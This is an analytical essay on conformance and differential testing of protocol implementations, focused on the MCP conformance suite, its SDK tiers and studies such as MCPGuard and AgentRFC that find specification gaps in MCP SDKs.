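A request to a website usually passes through a proxy, which filters, stores or redirects requests, before it reaches the server that answers, and both have to parse it. In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) looked for requests that proxies and servers interpret differently. They studied HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's main protocol that proxies still commonly use to talk to the servers behind them. Only senders have to follow its formal grammar, and with few exceptions, receivers may interpret a malformed message as they like.

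Kallus and colleagues set up more than thirty web servers and had each one report how it had interpreted a request. They also placed a program behind each proxy that returned exactly the bytes the proxy had forwarded, which revealed any changes the proxy had made.

Their fuzzer reported only differences that were both "meaningful" and "durable". Meaningful differences excluded behavior that the standard allows, which the researchers identified by first sending each server diagnostic requests and recording its permitted quirks. A difference was durable if the servers still handled the input differently after at least one proxy had processed it. A proxy that rewrites a malformed message into a clean one removes the difference, as the payment checker does when it writes out the JSON again.

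They found 122 differences and considered 39 of them exploitable. Developers had fixed 68 by the time of publication. One difference was in how programs read the number that gives a message's length. The LiteSpeed server treated a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it read `010` as 8, while the proxies in front of it read 10. The server and the proxies then disagreed about where one message ended and the next began.

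The fault was in LiteSpeed. The proxy HAProxy already followed the standard, but its developers made it remove leading zeros after they heard that this would protect LiteSpeed. After a report about another disagreement, Google and Akamai each changed their proxies, but further tests showed that neither change was sufficient.

An agent's tool call can also pass through several parsers written by different teams: in the agent framework, the SDKs on both sides and perhaps a checker.

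### Majorities and shared code

A difference in output doesn't show which program is wrong. To measure compiler quality, McKeeman suggested treating the majority's result as correct and counting how often each compiler was outvoted in a million tests. The developers of an outvoted compiler could then fix it or prove the majority wrong.

Brubaker and colleagues found a case where the majority was wrong. A certificate authority can forbid the authority below it from adding further intermediate authorities. The standard still allows one more certificate at the end of the chain, even if that certificate belongs to an authority. Six of the eight libraries and all the browsers rejected such a chain. GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted it, but MatrixSSL did so only because it ignored the restriction. GnuTLS was the only library that implemented the rule correctly, and a majority vote would have marked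 it as faulty. The researchers determined which behavior was correct by checking the rule in the standard.

JSON has no rule for handling repeated names. Kallus and colleagues argue that everyone involved in an exploitable disagreement should be held responsible, since a harmless quirk in one program can become dangerous when someone releases another. That makes sense as a policy for fixing software, but a tester can't use it to decide which of two amounts is right.

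Agreement between programs is also weak evidence that they are correct, since it can come from a shared misreading, as Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge. The HTTP Garden study includes a smaller example. HTTP/1.1 allows only digits in lengths, but Python's standard function for reading whole numbers has also accepted underscores between digits since version 3.6. The Python servers AIOHTTP, Gunicorn and Tornado all relied on that function, so they accepted lengths that HTTP forbids. Comparing only these three would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it because they also tested software that did not use Python's function.

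Shared code can have the same effect. BoringSSL began as a copy of OpenSSL, and NEZHA found one disagreement between them and 33 between OpenSSL and mbedTLS, an unrelated library. The two related libraries may agree so often because both are right or because they share the same mistakes, and a low count can't show which. The same doubt applies to differential tests of MCP implementations that share an SDK.

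## The MCP conformance suite and its SDK tiers

MCP has official SDKs for ten programming languages. Each implements the same English specification, which its maintainers could have misread in different ways. The project's conformance suite tests each SDK against the specification, so it can catch a mistake that all ten share. The results help decide each SDK's tier, a public grade from 1 (fully supported) to 3 (experimental).

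### How the suite runs a test

The suite can act as either a client or a server. To test a server, it connects as a client, sends requests and records the replies. To test a client, it starts a server, launches the client with that server's address, and records what the client sends. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025), the suite's manual, calls one such exchange a scenario, for example `tools-list`. The suite then runs checks on the recorded messages and saves each result in `checks.json`. Because it checks only behavior visible from outside, it can test an SDK in any language.

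An SDK does nothing until someone writes a program with it, so *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed that the maintainers of each SDK build an example server with prescribed tools. One tool, `say_hello`, returns a line of text, another returns an image, and a third logs three events while it works. Harper and Weinberger started with servers because far more developers write servers than clients. Because the maintainers write the example server, a pass covers only the way they used the SDK there. A company that builds on the same SDK can still use it wrongly.

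### A mismatched header

The July 2026 revision requires every HTTP request to repeat the method and the tool's name in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A gateway in front of the server can then route or block a call without parsing the JSON. But the tool's name now stands in two places, which creates the same danger as a repeated name in a JSON object. In this constructed request, the header and the body disagree:

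```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: check_balance

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Example Ltd", "amount": 500 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
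      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

A gateway that permits only `check_balance` would let this request through, and a server that doesn't compare the headers with the body would then make a payment. Servers must reject requests whose headers and body don't match, according to the project's post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The suite sends a request with invalid headers and checks separately that the server rejects it and that it returns the right error code. The error code check is useful because a server might reject the request for an unrelated reason, such as a missing `_meta` field, without ever comparing the names.

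The same scenario family includes requests that a server must accept. For example, header names are case-insensitive, and clients encode some values before putting them in a header. A server that compared the encoded value directly with the plain value in the body would reject valid requests.

### A mixed-up login

MCP handles authorization with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The client sends the user to an authorization server. Once the user agrees, the authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token.

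One MCP client often connects to many servers, which may use different authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The defense is a parameter called `iss`, which identifies the issuer of the response. The client must compare it with the issuer it expected before it redeems the code. An authorization server can advertise in its metadata that it supplies `iss`, which gives the client five cases to handle:

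| Server advertises `iss` | `iss` in the response | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Matches | Redeem the code |
| Yes | Differs | Stop |
| Yes | Missing | Stop |
| No | Differs | Stop |
| No | Missing | Redeem the code |

The suite acts as the authorization server and varies its response. It can detect whether a client accepts a response because the client then goes on to redeem the code. A client that refused everything would handle three of the five cases correctly, so the suite also has to check that clients continue when they should. It also checks that the client compares the two values exactly as written, so that an extra slash at the end of an address counts as a mismatch.

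Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP at Anthropic who leads the work on the conformance suite, listed simulated attacks among the suite's benefits in the outline of an April talk. An ordinary interoperability test would probably miss a fault in how a program handles a false `iss`, because two non-malicious programs never send each other one.

### Known failures

Maintainers usually run the suite automatically after each code change. If an SDK doesn't pass everything yet, they can use a baseline file to list the scenarios they expect to fail. The run then fails only if a scenario outside the list fails or a scenario on the list passes. The second condition forces maintainers to delete an entry once they have fixed the fault, so the run will fail if the fault comes back.

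### What the tiers require

Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* combines the test results with requirements on maintenance, of which these are the main ones:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new protocol features | Before the specification's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
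| New issues sorted | Within 2 business days | Within a month | No requirement |

The percentages cover only the tests that apply to the specification version the SDK targets. They exclude pending or skipped tests, tests of experimental features, and tests whose correctness is disputed. They also exclude tests of compatibility with older versions unless the SDK claims to support those versions. Extensions such as Tasks, for long-running work, aren't required for any tier. The rules make no exception for failures listed in a baseline file, so a baseline can keep a build running but shouldn't raise an SDK's score.

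Suppose the suite has 40 tests for a server, of which four are pending, four cover experimental features and two are in dispute. The remaining 30 count toward the SDK's tier. An SDK must pass all 30 for Tier 1 and at least 24 for Tier 2. Each test has the same weight, so an SDK that fails six tests of minor features gets the same 80 percent as one that fails six tests of authorization. A developer choosing a Tier 2 SDK should look at the list of failures as well as the grade.

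An SDK may lose its tier if tests on its latest stable release fail continuously for four weeks. One failing test can move it from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and failures in more than 20 percent of tests can move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. MCP's SDK Working Group decides each case and records its reasons. It also approves promotions, which maintainers request by opening a public issue with their evidence.

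### Where the SDKs stand

Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* lists TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust in Tier 1, Java and Ruby in Tier 2, and Swift, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. Ruby has since moved up to Tier 1 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the tier rules, six of the ten SDKs therefore pass every test that counts toward a tier.

Ruby's progress also shows that the pass rate alone does not determine an SDK's tier. In March 2026 its SDK passed 83.3 percent of the server tests, above the Tier 2 threshold, but the working group assessed it as Tier 3. It had no client for the suite to test and no published roadmap. By July 27, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), it passed 100 percent of both the server and the client scenarios and had reached Tier 2. Those scenarios belonged to the two 2025 revisions it implemented, and the new revision came out the next day. The announcement of its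 promotion to Tier 1 also reports 100 percent, with support for the July revision. A score means little without the protocol version, since the same percentage can refer to different sets of tests.

### No final proposal without a test

A conformance suite can fall behind its specification. An SDK could then score 100 percent and lack the newest features, because nobody has written tests for them. The MCP project addressed this with SEP-2484. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the numbered document in which somebody proposes a change to MCP.)

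A SEP becomes Accepted when the project's Core Maintainers approve it and Final when the remaining work is done. That work used to include a reference implementation but no test. SEP-2484 argues that a reference implementation shows only that somebody can build the feature and what one valid interpretation of it looks like. A Rust maintainer can't learn much from a TypeScript reference implementation about whether the Rust code is correct.

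Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes observable behavior can't become Final until its sponsor, the maintainer who guides it through review, has seen to the following:

1. The conformance suite contains a scenario for the proposal.
2. A traceability file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification section. Next to each stands the check that tests it or a reason for leaving it out.
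3. The reference implementation passes the scenario.

A failed check on a SHOULD produces a warning instead of a failure, and a MAY needs no entry. The sponsor confirms that the file is complete, and the suite's maintainers review the test code. Anyone reading the file can quickly see if a proposal has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions. Such a proposal may be hard to test, or the test's author may have stopped early, in which case the sponsor should object.

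The project considered requiring tests before accepting a proposal, but authors would then have written tests for proposals that the maintainers later rejected. It still encourages authors to draft tests early, because turning a sentence into a test often reveals that the sentence is ambiguous, and ambiguity is easy to correct before anyone has built on it. The QUIC teams found such ambiguities by running their implementations against each other, but writing a test can expose them before a second implementation exists.

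### When the test is wrong

The person who writes a test can also misread the specification, so SEP-2484 treats any contradiction between a test and the specification as a bug in the test.

An implementer who suspects such a bug opens an issue and cites the relevant passage. If a suite maintainer labels the test as disputed, it stops counting toward the tiers until the project settles the question. Usually somebody corrects the test, clarifies the specification, or closes the dispute with an explanation. If the two sides can't agree on what the text means, either can ask the Core Maintainers for a ruling.

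mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a status report for an SDK from outside the project, has a small example of a contested result. In the tests of MCP's new stateless design, mcpkit passed 25 and failed one. Its developers attribute the failure to the test, over whether a field called `requiredCapabilities` should hold a list or an object.

This procedure reduces the risk Dusseault and Sparks warned about, that private understandings replace the written standard. An MCP maintainer who wants to excuse an SDK's behavior has to find support in the specification or get it changed. But if the test's author and every SDK's developers misread the specification in the same way, nobody has a reason to open a dispute, and the mistake can go unnoticed.

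To protect maintainers from sudden changes in their scores, the project assesses tiers against a fixed release of the suite. A new check affects scores only when the project adopts a later release.

### Why the suite has no recorded traces

The first plan for MCP conformance testing, SEP-1627, relied on golden traces, recordings of correct exchanges. A tester would have compared an SDK's messages with the recording. Harper and Weinberger still expected this approach in October 2025 and described the example servers as a simplified first version. SEP-2484 dropped the traces and kept the scenarios, explaining briefly that the project gave up "language-neutral fixtures for runtime expressiveness".

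A recording is plain data that a maintainer can use from any language. A scenario is a TypeScript program, but it can respond to what it receives. For example, a tool may need the user's confirmation mid-call. The server then returns a value called `requestState`, which the client must send back unchanged with the user's answer. Each server generates its own value, so a fixed recording can't contain the right one. A scenario can read the value and return it. It can also alter the value to check that the server refuses it, and the suite includes such a check.

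### The July 2026 revision

The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP was the first to require conformance tests as part of the proposal process. It was also the largest change to the protocol since its launch, removing sessions, adding new headers and tightening authorization. The project locked the release candidate on May 21 and gave SDK maintainers and client developers ten weeks to try it. On release day, the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new revision, and the project listed the Rust SDK's support as a beta.

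mcpkit's report reproduces the suite's traceability data for twelve of the revision's proposals, as they stood in June. They contain 159 entries. Sorting the exclusions by their stated reasons gives this breakdown:

| Status of the requirement | Entries |
|---|---|
| Has a check | 79 |
| Has a named check that nobody has written yet | 2 |
| Excluded because another proposal replaced it or it moved to an extension | 18 |
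| Excluded because the suite lacks the means to test it so far | 9 |
| Excluded for other reasons, mostly because it isn't observable | 51 |
| **Total** | **159** |

The suite had checks for 79 of 141 requirements, or 56 percent, excluding 18 that no longer apply. An SDK could therefore have violated many of the untested requirements and still received a perfect score. The figure is rough because some entries repeat each other and a check may test only one example of a broad rule. It also leaves out older parts of the specification, because SEP-2484 isn't retroactive.

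Six of the nine gaps concern clients that talk to a server on the same computer through stdio, the standard input and output of a program. The suite could not yet test these clients. The other three gaps concern authorization. Both missing checks belong to SEP-2243, the proposal for the new headers. The new requirement probably didn't apply to that proposal, because Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* already listed it as Final in May, when SEP-2484 was not yet on the list.

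The same list shows that the stateless design and the new method for asking the user questions were still only Accepted in May, so SDK maintainers may have had to start on the biggest changes before the tests were complete. The next cycle should give them more time. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), every proposal must be Final two and a half months before a release, and Tier 1 SDKs should have beta versions a month after that deadline, so the scenarios will exist before the betas. If an SDK is late, the project will document the gap and release the specification anyway.

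### Testing programs in use

Carleton presented version 1.0 of the suite in Amsterdam in September with Felix Weinberger, who co-wrote the tier system. Their talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026) covered lessons from the July revision and introduced a hosted testing service that developers can use to test their deployed clients and servers.

This covers faults that an SDK's example server can't have, such as a wrong setting or a gateway that strips a header. But a company's server offers its own tools rather than prescribed ones like `say_hello`, so scenarios that call the prescribed tools presumably won't work on it. Tests of headers, versions and error codes should still work.

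The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, has described a similar tool called MCP Debugger. It runs many of the suite's checks on live servers, and its developer contributes new checks to the suite based on real failures. Such checks also help locate the fault when a client and a server fail to work together.

MCP also has an interoperability event of the older kind. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for login and identity, invited companies to test the security of their MCP-based agents with each other and enter the results in a matrix. To take part, a company had to show one successful test with a partner by October 16, 2026. This minimum is far below the full matrix of the QUIC teams, but the event tests pairs of independent products, which the conformance suite doesn't do.

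### What needs no test

SEP-2484 defines observable behavior as what the other side of a connection can detect. This includes messages, HTTP status codes, headers and login redirects and, for local programs, output and exit codes. Requirements on how a client displays something or how a program works internally are "not protocol-observable". They need an entry in the traceability file with a reason, but no test. If all of a proposal's requirements are unobservable, it needs no scenario.

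Some exclusions are clearly right. A client should show the user a meaningful message when registration fails, but a test server can't see the user's screen. In other cases, testers can detect violations of a rule about internal behavior. For example, servers must protect `requestState` against tampering, and a server that accepts an altered value breaks that rule.

A few of the exclusions look too generous. When a server asks the client several questions at once, each question needs a unique name in a JSON object. The traceability file excludes this rule because the suite's JSON parser merges repeated names before any check can run. The raw message still contains the repeated names, so this is a limitation of the suite, not the protocol. The file also excludes the rule that a client must not share stored results between users with different access rights, although a test server could observe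 some violations. For example, if a client switches to a second user's access token and then calls a tool that only the first user's list contained, it has probably reused that list.

The suite tests almost nothing about what messages mean. For example, the July revision requires a server's question to the client to relate to the request the client made. The suite excludes this requirement because checking it would require an understanding of what the application does. The suite also doesn't check the unit of a payment or what an agent framework does to a result after decoding it.

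## What the MCP suite did not find in the official SDKs

A Tier 1 SDK can pass every required test and still violate parts of the specification. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for messages and actions that the specification rules out but the Tier 1 Python and TypeScript SDKs allow. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. When they ran the official conformance suite on the same versions, both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks.

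Clients and servers built on an SDK inherit its gaps unless their developers add the missing checks.

### A number without its limits

MCP's requirements are split between a schema and prose documents. The schema defines the fields of each message, and the project generates its JSON Schema version automatically from TypeScript code. The prose documents contain the rules that a schema can't easily express, such as what a server must check before it acts. Sun and colleagues built a tool, also called MCPGuard, that handles the schema and the prose separately.

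The field `costPriority` shows how the tool uses the schema. An MCP server can ask the client's host to run a language model on its behalf, a feature called sampling. The request may include preferences for the choice of model, and `costPriority` expresses how much a low price matters. The schema limits it to values from 0 to 1. In simplified form:

```json
"costPriority": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 }
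```

The Python SDK defines the same field with Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types:

```python
costPriority: float | None
```

This means any decimal number, or nothing. The type survived the translation from the schema into Python, but the limits did not.

MCPGuard finds such losses by converting the schema and the SDK's data definitions into the same kind of record and comparing them field by field. It checks whether each field is required, and its allowed values, numeric range, length and format. It ignores differences that don't matter, such as when an SDK keeps a message's identifier in a separate outer object. The comparison doesn't use a language model.

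A mismatch between two definitions doesn't prove a gap, because the SDK may check the value somewhere else. MCPGuard therefore builds an object that is valid except for one field and passes it to the SDK's own validation code. The Python SDK accepted an object with `costPriority` set to 1001. If a host multiplied each preference by a model's score and added up the results, this value would outweigh all the others.

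Another gap, which is harder to notice, occurs when a message omits a field that the schema requires and the SDK fills in a default value. The application receives the same object as if the sender had supplied that value, so a test that examines only the parsed object can't detect the omission.

### Asking a language model about the prose rules

From the prose, MCPGuard collected 485 sentences containing words such as MUST. For each sentence, it extracted search terms, gathered the SDK functions that contained them, and cut the result off at 4,000 characters. It then used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 to assess whether this code seemed to lack a check that the sentence required. It ran the assessment three times and kept the candidate violation if at least two answers reported one.

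One of these rules concerns questions that a server sends to the user through the client. A client can support questions that the user answers in a form, questions that send the user to a web address, or both. The client announces which kinds it supports, and the server must not send any other kind. The code that MCPGuard retrieved for this rule checked only whether the client supported questions at all. A schema can't catch this violation, because the forbidden question is a valid message and breaks the rule only if the client didn't announce support for that kind earlier.

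The model was given only part of the code, so MCPGuard then examined each candidate in its full context and decided whether the SDK was responsible for the rule. Where possible, it also ran a small program that set up a connection and carried out the forbidden action. One candidate was a function that appeared to handle requests before a connection had been initialized. When the program sent such a request, another layer of the SDK rejected it with error -32602.

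Most of the model's candidates failed this examination:

| Source of the candidate | Python, confirmed | TypeScript, confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the schema | 11 of 26 | 16 of 18 | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Language model reading prose rules | 2 of 21 | 3 of 18 | 5 of 39 (13%) |

All 39 of the model's candidates had received at least two of three votes, so the votes were a poor guide to correctness. Asking the model again can correct a careless answer, but not one that is wrong because part of the code was missing.

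The 13 percent covers only false alarms, not gaps that MCPGuard missed. MCPGuard found no relevant code for 136 of the 485 rules in the Python SDK and 146 in the TypeScript SDK, and it skipped those rules without counting them as satisfied. Sun and colleagues also didn't estimate how often the model wrongly passed the code it checked. The SDKs could therefore have gaps that neither the official suite nor MCPGuard found.

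### Why the official suite passed both SDKs

A second suite, from the company Yaw Labs, did no better than the official one. Both SDKs passed all its required checks, with overall grades of 96 and 94. Sun and colleagues explain that both suites send mostly valid messages, which can't expose a missing check in an SDK. A test client built on the same SDK can also refuse to send a faulty message, so the server never receives it. MCPGuard therefore uses a separate program to send raw messages where needed.

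Sun and colleagues ran the two suites against example servers, but `costPriority` is in a request that a server sends to a client. No test of a server could have shown that a client accepts 1001. The official suite also tests clients, so it could include this case by sending the value and checking whether the client returns an error.

The MCP project's new rule that every proposal needs a test may not close this kind of gap. The traceability file lists each MUST and SHOULD in a proposal's text. A limit such as `"maximum": 1` is in the schema and contains neither word, so a complete file could still omit it.

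Sun and colleagues also used an unfinished version of the suite, 0.2.0-alpha.9. Carleton and Weinberger presented version 1.0 in September. The study checked Python SDK 1.26.0 and TypeScript SDK 1.29.0 against the November 2025 revision of the protocol. Both SDKs have since moved to a second major version, which Model Context Protocol (2026) released in beta before the July 2026 revision. By October 2, PyPI (2026), the site that distributes Python packages, had version 2.3.0 of the Python SDK.

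But many applications can't easily move to the new version. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) tested recent releases of four agent frameworks and found that three still required a Python SDK below version 2. Applications built on those three will benefit only if the maintainers also fix the gaps in the older SDK versions.

### Twenty-five gaps, seven of them in both SDKs

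Adding 13 and 19 gives 32, but this counts some gaps twice. Sun and colleagues report how many of each kind occur in both SDKs, so the number of distinct gaps follows by subtraction. (A URI is an identifier such as a web address, and a URI template is one with blanks to fill in.)

| What the SDK fails to enforce | Python | TypeScript | In both | Distinct gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a required field | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
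| Range of a number | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Format of a URI | 3 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| Format of a URI template | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A check before an action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits of an announced capability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An authorization rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** | **7** | **25** |

A differential test that sent the same messages to both SDKs, without using the schema or the prose, could reveal at most 18 of the 25 gaps, because only those occur in one SDK but not the other (six in Python and 12 in TypeScript). For example, a `costPriority` of 1001 would reveal a difference because the TypeScript SDK enforces the range and the Python SDK doesn't. The test would reveal all 18 only if its generator produced a suitable message for each.

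The remaining seven are shared misreadings, where both SDKs allow something that the specification, as Sun and colleagues interpret it, forbids. The developers may have understood the rule and left the check for later, but either way, comparing the two SDKs would not reveal the gap. A third SDK that enforced the rule would expose it. MCP has eight more official SDKs, so comparing all ten might reveal some of the seven, though the study doesn't cover the other eight.

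### Does a receiver have to reject a malformed address?

Of the 27 records that came from the schema, 21 concern the JSON Schema keyword `format`, as applied to URIs, URI templates and binary data. A field with `"format": "uri"` should contain a URI, and Sun and colleagues count a gap if the SDK accepts other text there.

JSON Schema doesn't necessarily support this. In the 2020-12 version, which Sun and colleagues cite for their constraints, `format` is an annotation by default. A validator reports that the field should hold a URI but still accepts the text `not a web address`. Whoever writes the schema can opt for stricter treatment, and an application can always do its own checking. The `minimum` and `maximum` limits on `costPriority`, however, always restrict which values are valid.

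This is a problem for the study by its own definition. Sun and colleagues define a gap in this category as a failure to enforce a constraint that leads the SDK to accept a message the schema rejects. Under the default treatment, a schema doesn't reject anything because of its format. Removing the 21 records changes the results considerably:

| | All records | Without `format` |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the Python SDK | 13 | 6 |
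| Gaps in the TypeScript SDK | 19 | 5 |
| Distinct gaps | 25 | 8 |
| In both SDKs | 7 | 3 |
| Most that a comparison of the two could reveal | 18 | 5 |

The main finding still holds on this stricter count. Eight requirements remain that at least one SDK failed to enforce, including three that neither enforced, even though both passed the official suite. But the figures of 13 and 19 depend heavily on an interpretation that would have to be confirmed in the MCP specification.

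One reason to prefer the stricter interpretation is that rejecting ordinary text in a URI field would expose the sender's mistake early, as Thomson and Schinazi recommend. Developers of both SDKs also seem to value some such checks. The Python SDK verifies ten URI fields that the TypeScript SDK doesn't, and the TypeScript SDK verifies the encoding of binary data. The developers also reproduced and confirmed the findings that Sun and colleagues reported. This shows that the SDKs accept these values, but not that they are required to reject them. HTTP/1.1 similarly leaves most such decisions to the receiver.

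The two SDKs should follow the same interpretation, whichever is right. At present, a TypeScript program can accept a malformed address and pass it to a Python program that rejects the whole message. Users would see this as an interoperability failure, even if JSON Schema allows both behaviors. One sentence in the specification stating whether receivers must check formats would give the suite a rule to test.

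Sun and colleagues also examined what happens in practice. They sent a few malformed but harmless values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from a list that included servers by Google, Microsoft and Adobe. When a client connects, it can give its own website and the address of its icon. All 32 servers accepted malformed addresses in both fields. The researchers then asked for a resource, such as a file, with a malformed identifier:

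| Response to the malformed resource identifier | Servers |
|---|---|
| Rejected it | 15 |
| Looked for the resource and reported that it didn't exist | 5 |
| Accepted it | 1 |
| Didn't support the request | 11 |

The result for websites and icons fits the claim that servers inherit an SDK's gaps. It is weak evidence of harm, though, because a server may never use a client's icon and so have little reason to check the address. Where the server had to act on the identifier, 15 of 21 rejected it, and another five gave a reasonable answer for an identifier that matches nothing.

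### Clause by clause through ten SDKs

MCPGuard covers two SDKs in depth. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) compares all ten official SDKs with 275 clauses of a 2025 version of the specification. Checking the 2,750 combinations with a commercial language model cost $541.87.

Each of the ten SDKs is written in a different programming language, so Yang and colleagues first converted them to a common form. Their program lists the functions in each SDK, where the code calls them, and under what conditions. For each clause, the language model suggests search terms, reads the matching parts of the code and decides whether the SDK implements the clause. If its confidence is too low, it tries other terms, and as a last resort it searches all of the code.

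This method can detect a notification that an SDK is able to send but doesn't send automatically. Under one clause, servers that have announced the `listChanged` capability should notify clients when their list of tools changes. In the TypeScript SDK, updating a tool triggers the notification. The Python SDK has a function that sends it, but adding a tool doesn't call this function, so Yang and colleagues count the clause as missing from that SDK.

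A developer using the Python SDK can call the function, and the server then follows the clause. The clause applies to servers, and the specification doesn't divide the work between an SDK and the program built on it. So the Python SDK isn't obviously at fault, although automatic notification is safer because developers don't have to remember to call the function.

In total, the analysis flagged 1,270 missing clauses, from 80 in the Go SDK to more than 200 in the PHP SDK. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large number of optional clauses in MCP. They include in this group every SHOULD and MAY, and also each MUST that applies only in certain circumstances. Most of the missing clauses are indeed optional by this definition, but so are most of the clauses in the specification. The shares, calculated from the figures for the individual SDKs, are almost the same:

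| Type of clause | Clauses | Checks across ten SDKs | Flagged as missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 590 | 275 | 47% |
| All others | 216 | 2,160 | 995 | 46% |

The published figures contain a few inconsistencies, but they are too small to affect the comparison. If developers skipped clauses because they were optional, the second share should be clearly higher. The table suggests that developers left out mandatory clauses just as often, or that the analysis flagged many mandatory clauses that are the application's responsibility.

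To measure accuracy, three experts reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. They agreed with 172 of the 200 flags, or 86 percent, but found that 27 of the 200 unflagged clauses were also missing from the SDKs. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed only 13 percent of their language model's candidates. For the Python SDK alone, the experts agreed with 13 of the 20 flags from Yang and colleagues, while Sun and colleagues confirmed 2 of their 21 candidates.

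Different models and SDK versions may explain some of the difference, but the two groups also applied different criteria. The experts in the larger study judged whether the SDK's code implemented a clause. Sun and colleagues judged whether the SDK had to prevent a violation, and demonstrated the violation in a running program where they could. The missing call in the Python SDK counts as a gap by the larger study's criterion, but might not by theirs. This helps explain why one study flagged 93 missing clauses in the Python SDK and the other confirmed only 13 gaps.

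Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20. Of the 20 reports on the Python SDK, the maintainers accepted 15 as ready for work and marked the other five as duplicates of the proposal for conformance testing. They also asked for "runnable tests that demonstrate the compliance failure", which could then become part of the official suite. In a further analysis, a language model judged the security relevance of each of the 1,270 missing clauses. It labeled all but five as potential risks, so the labels give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first.

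### Faults that take several messages

A single request can reveal the missing limit on `costPriority`. Other faults, such as the server sending a type of request that the client had not declared support for, appear only after a particular sequence of messages. Several tools generate such sequences automatically.

One such tool, mcp-statecheck, generates sequences of messages, compares the recorded exchanges, shortens the sequences and can replay them, according to Patodiya. In a constructed example, a client starts a tool call, cancels it, and starts another with the same identifier. One server answers the second call, while another treats it as already canceled. Before comparing the two recordings, the tool has to normalize details that always differ, such as timestamps, or it would report a difference every time. If the fault first appeared in a sequence of fifty messages, the tool might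 shorten the sequence to these three, much as McKeeman's system shortened C programs. The developer can then replay them after a repair.

Patodiya gives no results for mcp-statecheck, so it is unclear how many faults it finds in practice. If it uses agreement between implementations as its oracle, it would miss the seven gaps that the Python and TypeScript SDKs share. It also has less to test because the July 2026 revision removed MCP's initialization step. MCP still has longer exchanges, such as when a tool asks the user for confirmation in the middle of a call.

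Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, search for problematic sequences in a model of the protocol before they test any software. They use TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to the next. A program called TLC then explores every sequence of steps within fixed limits and reports any that leads to a forbidden state. The method has four stages:

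1. Extract the clauses from the specification and record how binding each one is. For MCP, this gave 37 clauses from eight documents.
2. Describe each clause as a step, with the party that takes it, what triggers it and what it changes. Attackers' steps stay separate from normal ones.
3. Let TLC check the model against 11 security conditions, one at a time.
4. Translate each sequence that breaks a condition into real requests and send them to an SDK or server.

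One of the conditions is that a login credential must stop working once its session has ended:

```
session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"
```

A sequence that breaks it is short: open a session, obtain a credential, close the session. If nothing in the protocol revokes the credential, TLC reports this sequence, and a tester can repeat it on a live server and try to use the credential afterwards. (MCP has since abolished sessions, so a test of the current revision would need a different condition.)

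TLC checked the 11 conditions against each of five agent protocols and found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. Zheng and Zhang then ran 42 tests on SDKs and reference servers and report that these confirmed violations in running software. They haven't published a list of the faults because they want to give developers time to fix them, so nobody outside the project can yet check the individual faults or compare them with the gaps that MCPGuard found.

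The 33 violations are also not 33 broken rules. Several of the 11 conditions go beyond what the protocols require, and Zheng and Zhang label each result by its origin:

| Origin of the condition | Example |
|---|---|
| A MUST in the specification | MCP servers must sanitize the output of tools |
| A SHOULD in the specification | MCP servers should enforce the expiry of access tokens |
| An addition by Zheng and Zhang | An A2A agent may pass on only permissions that it has itself |
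| A missing part of the protocol | ANP, a protocol at the white-paper stage, doesn't fully define how sessions begin and end |

The limit on delegating permissions would be a sensible addition to A2A, but an SDK can conform without it. McMillan and Zuck's formal model of QUIC had the narrower purpose of representing what the standard required.

Even the condition with a clear MUST is hard to apply to an SDK. Zheng and Zhang report that MCP's reference SDK does not sanitize tool output (remove harmful content from it). An SDK transports weather reports, web pages and source code, and it can't identify which text would be harmful to a particular application. The server's developer can better judge this, and the rule is addressed to servers.

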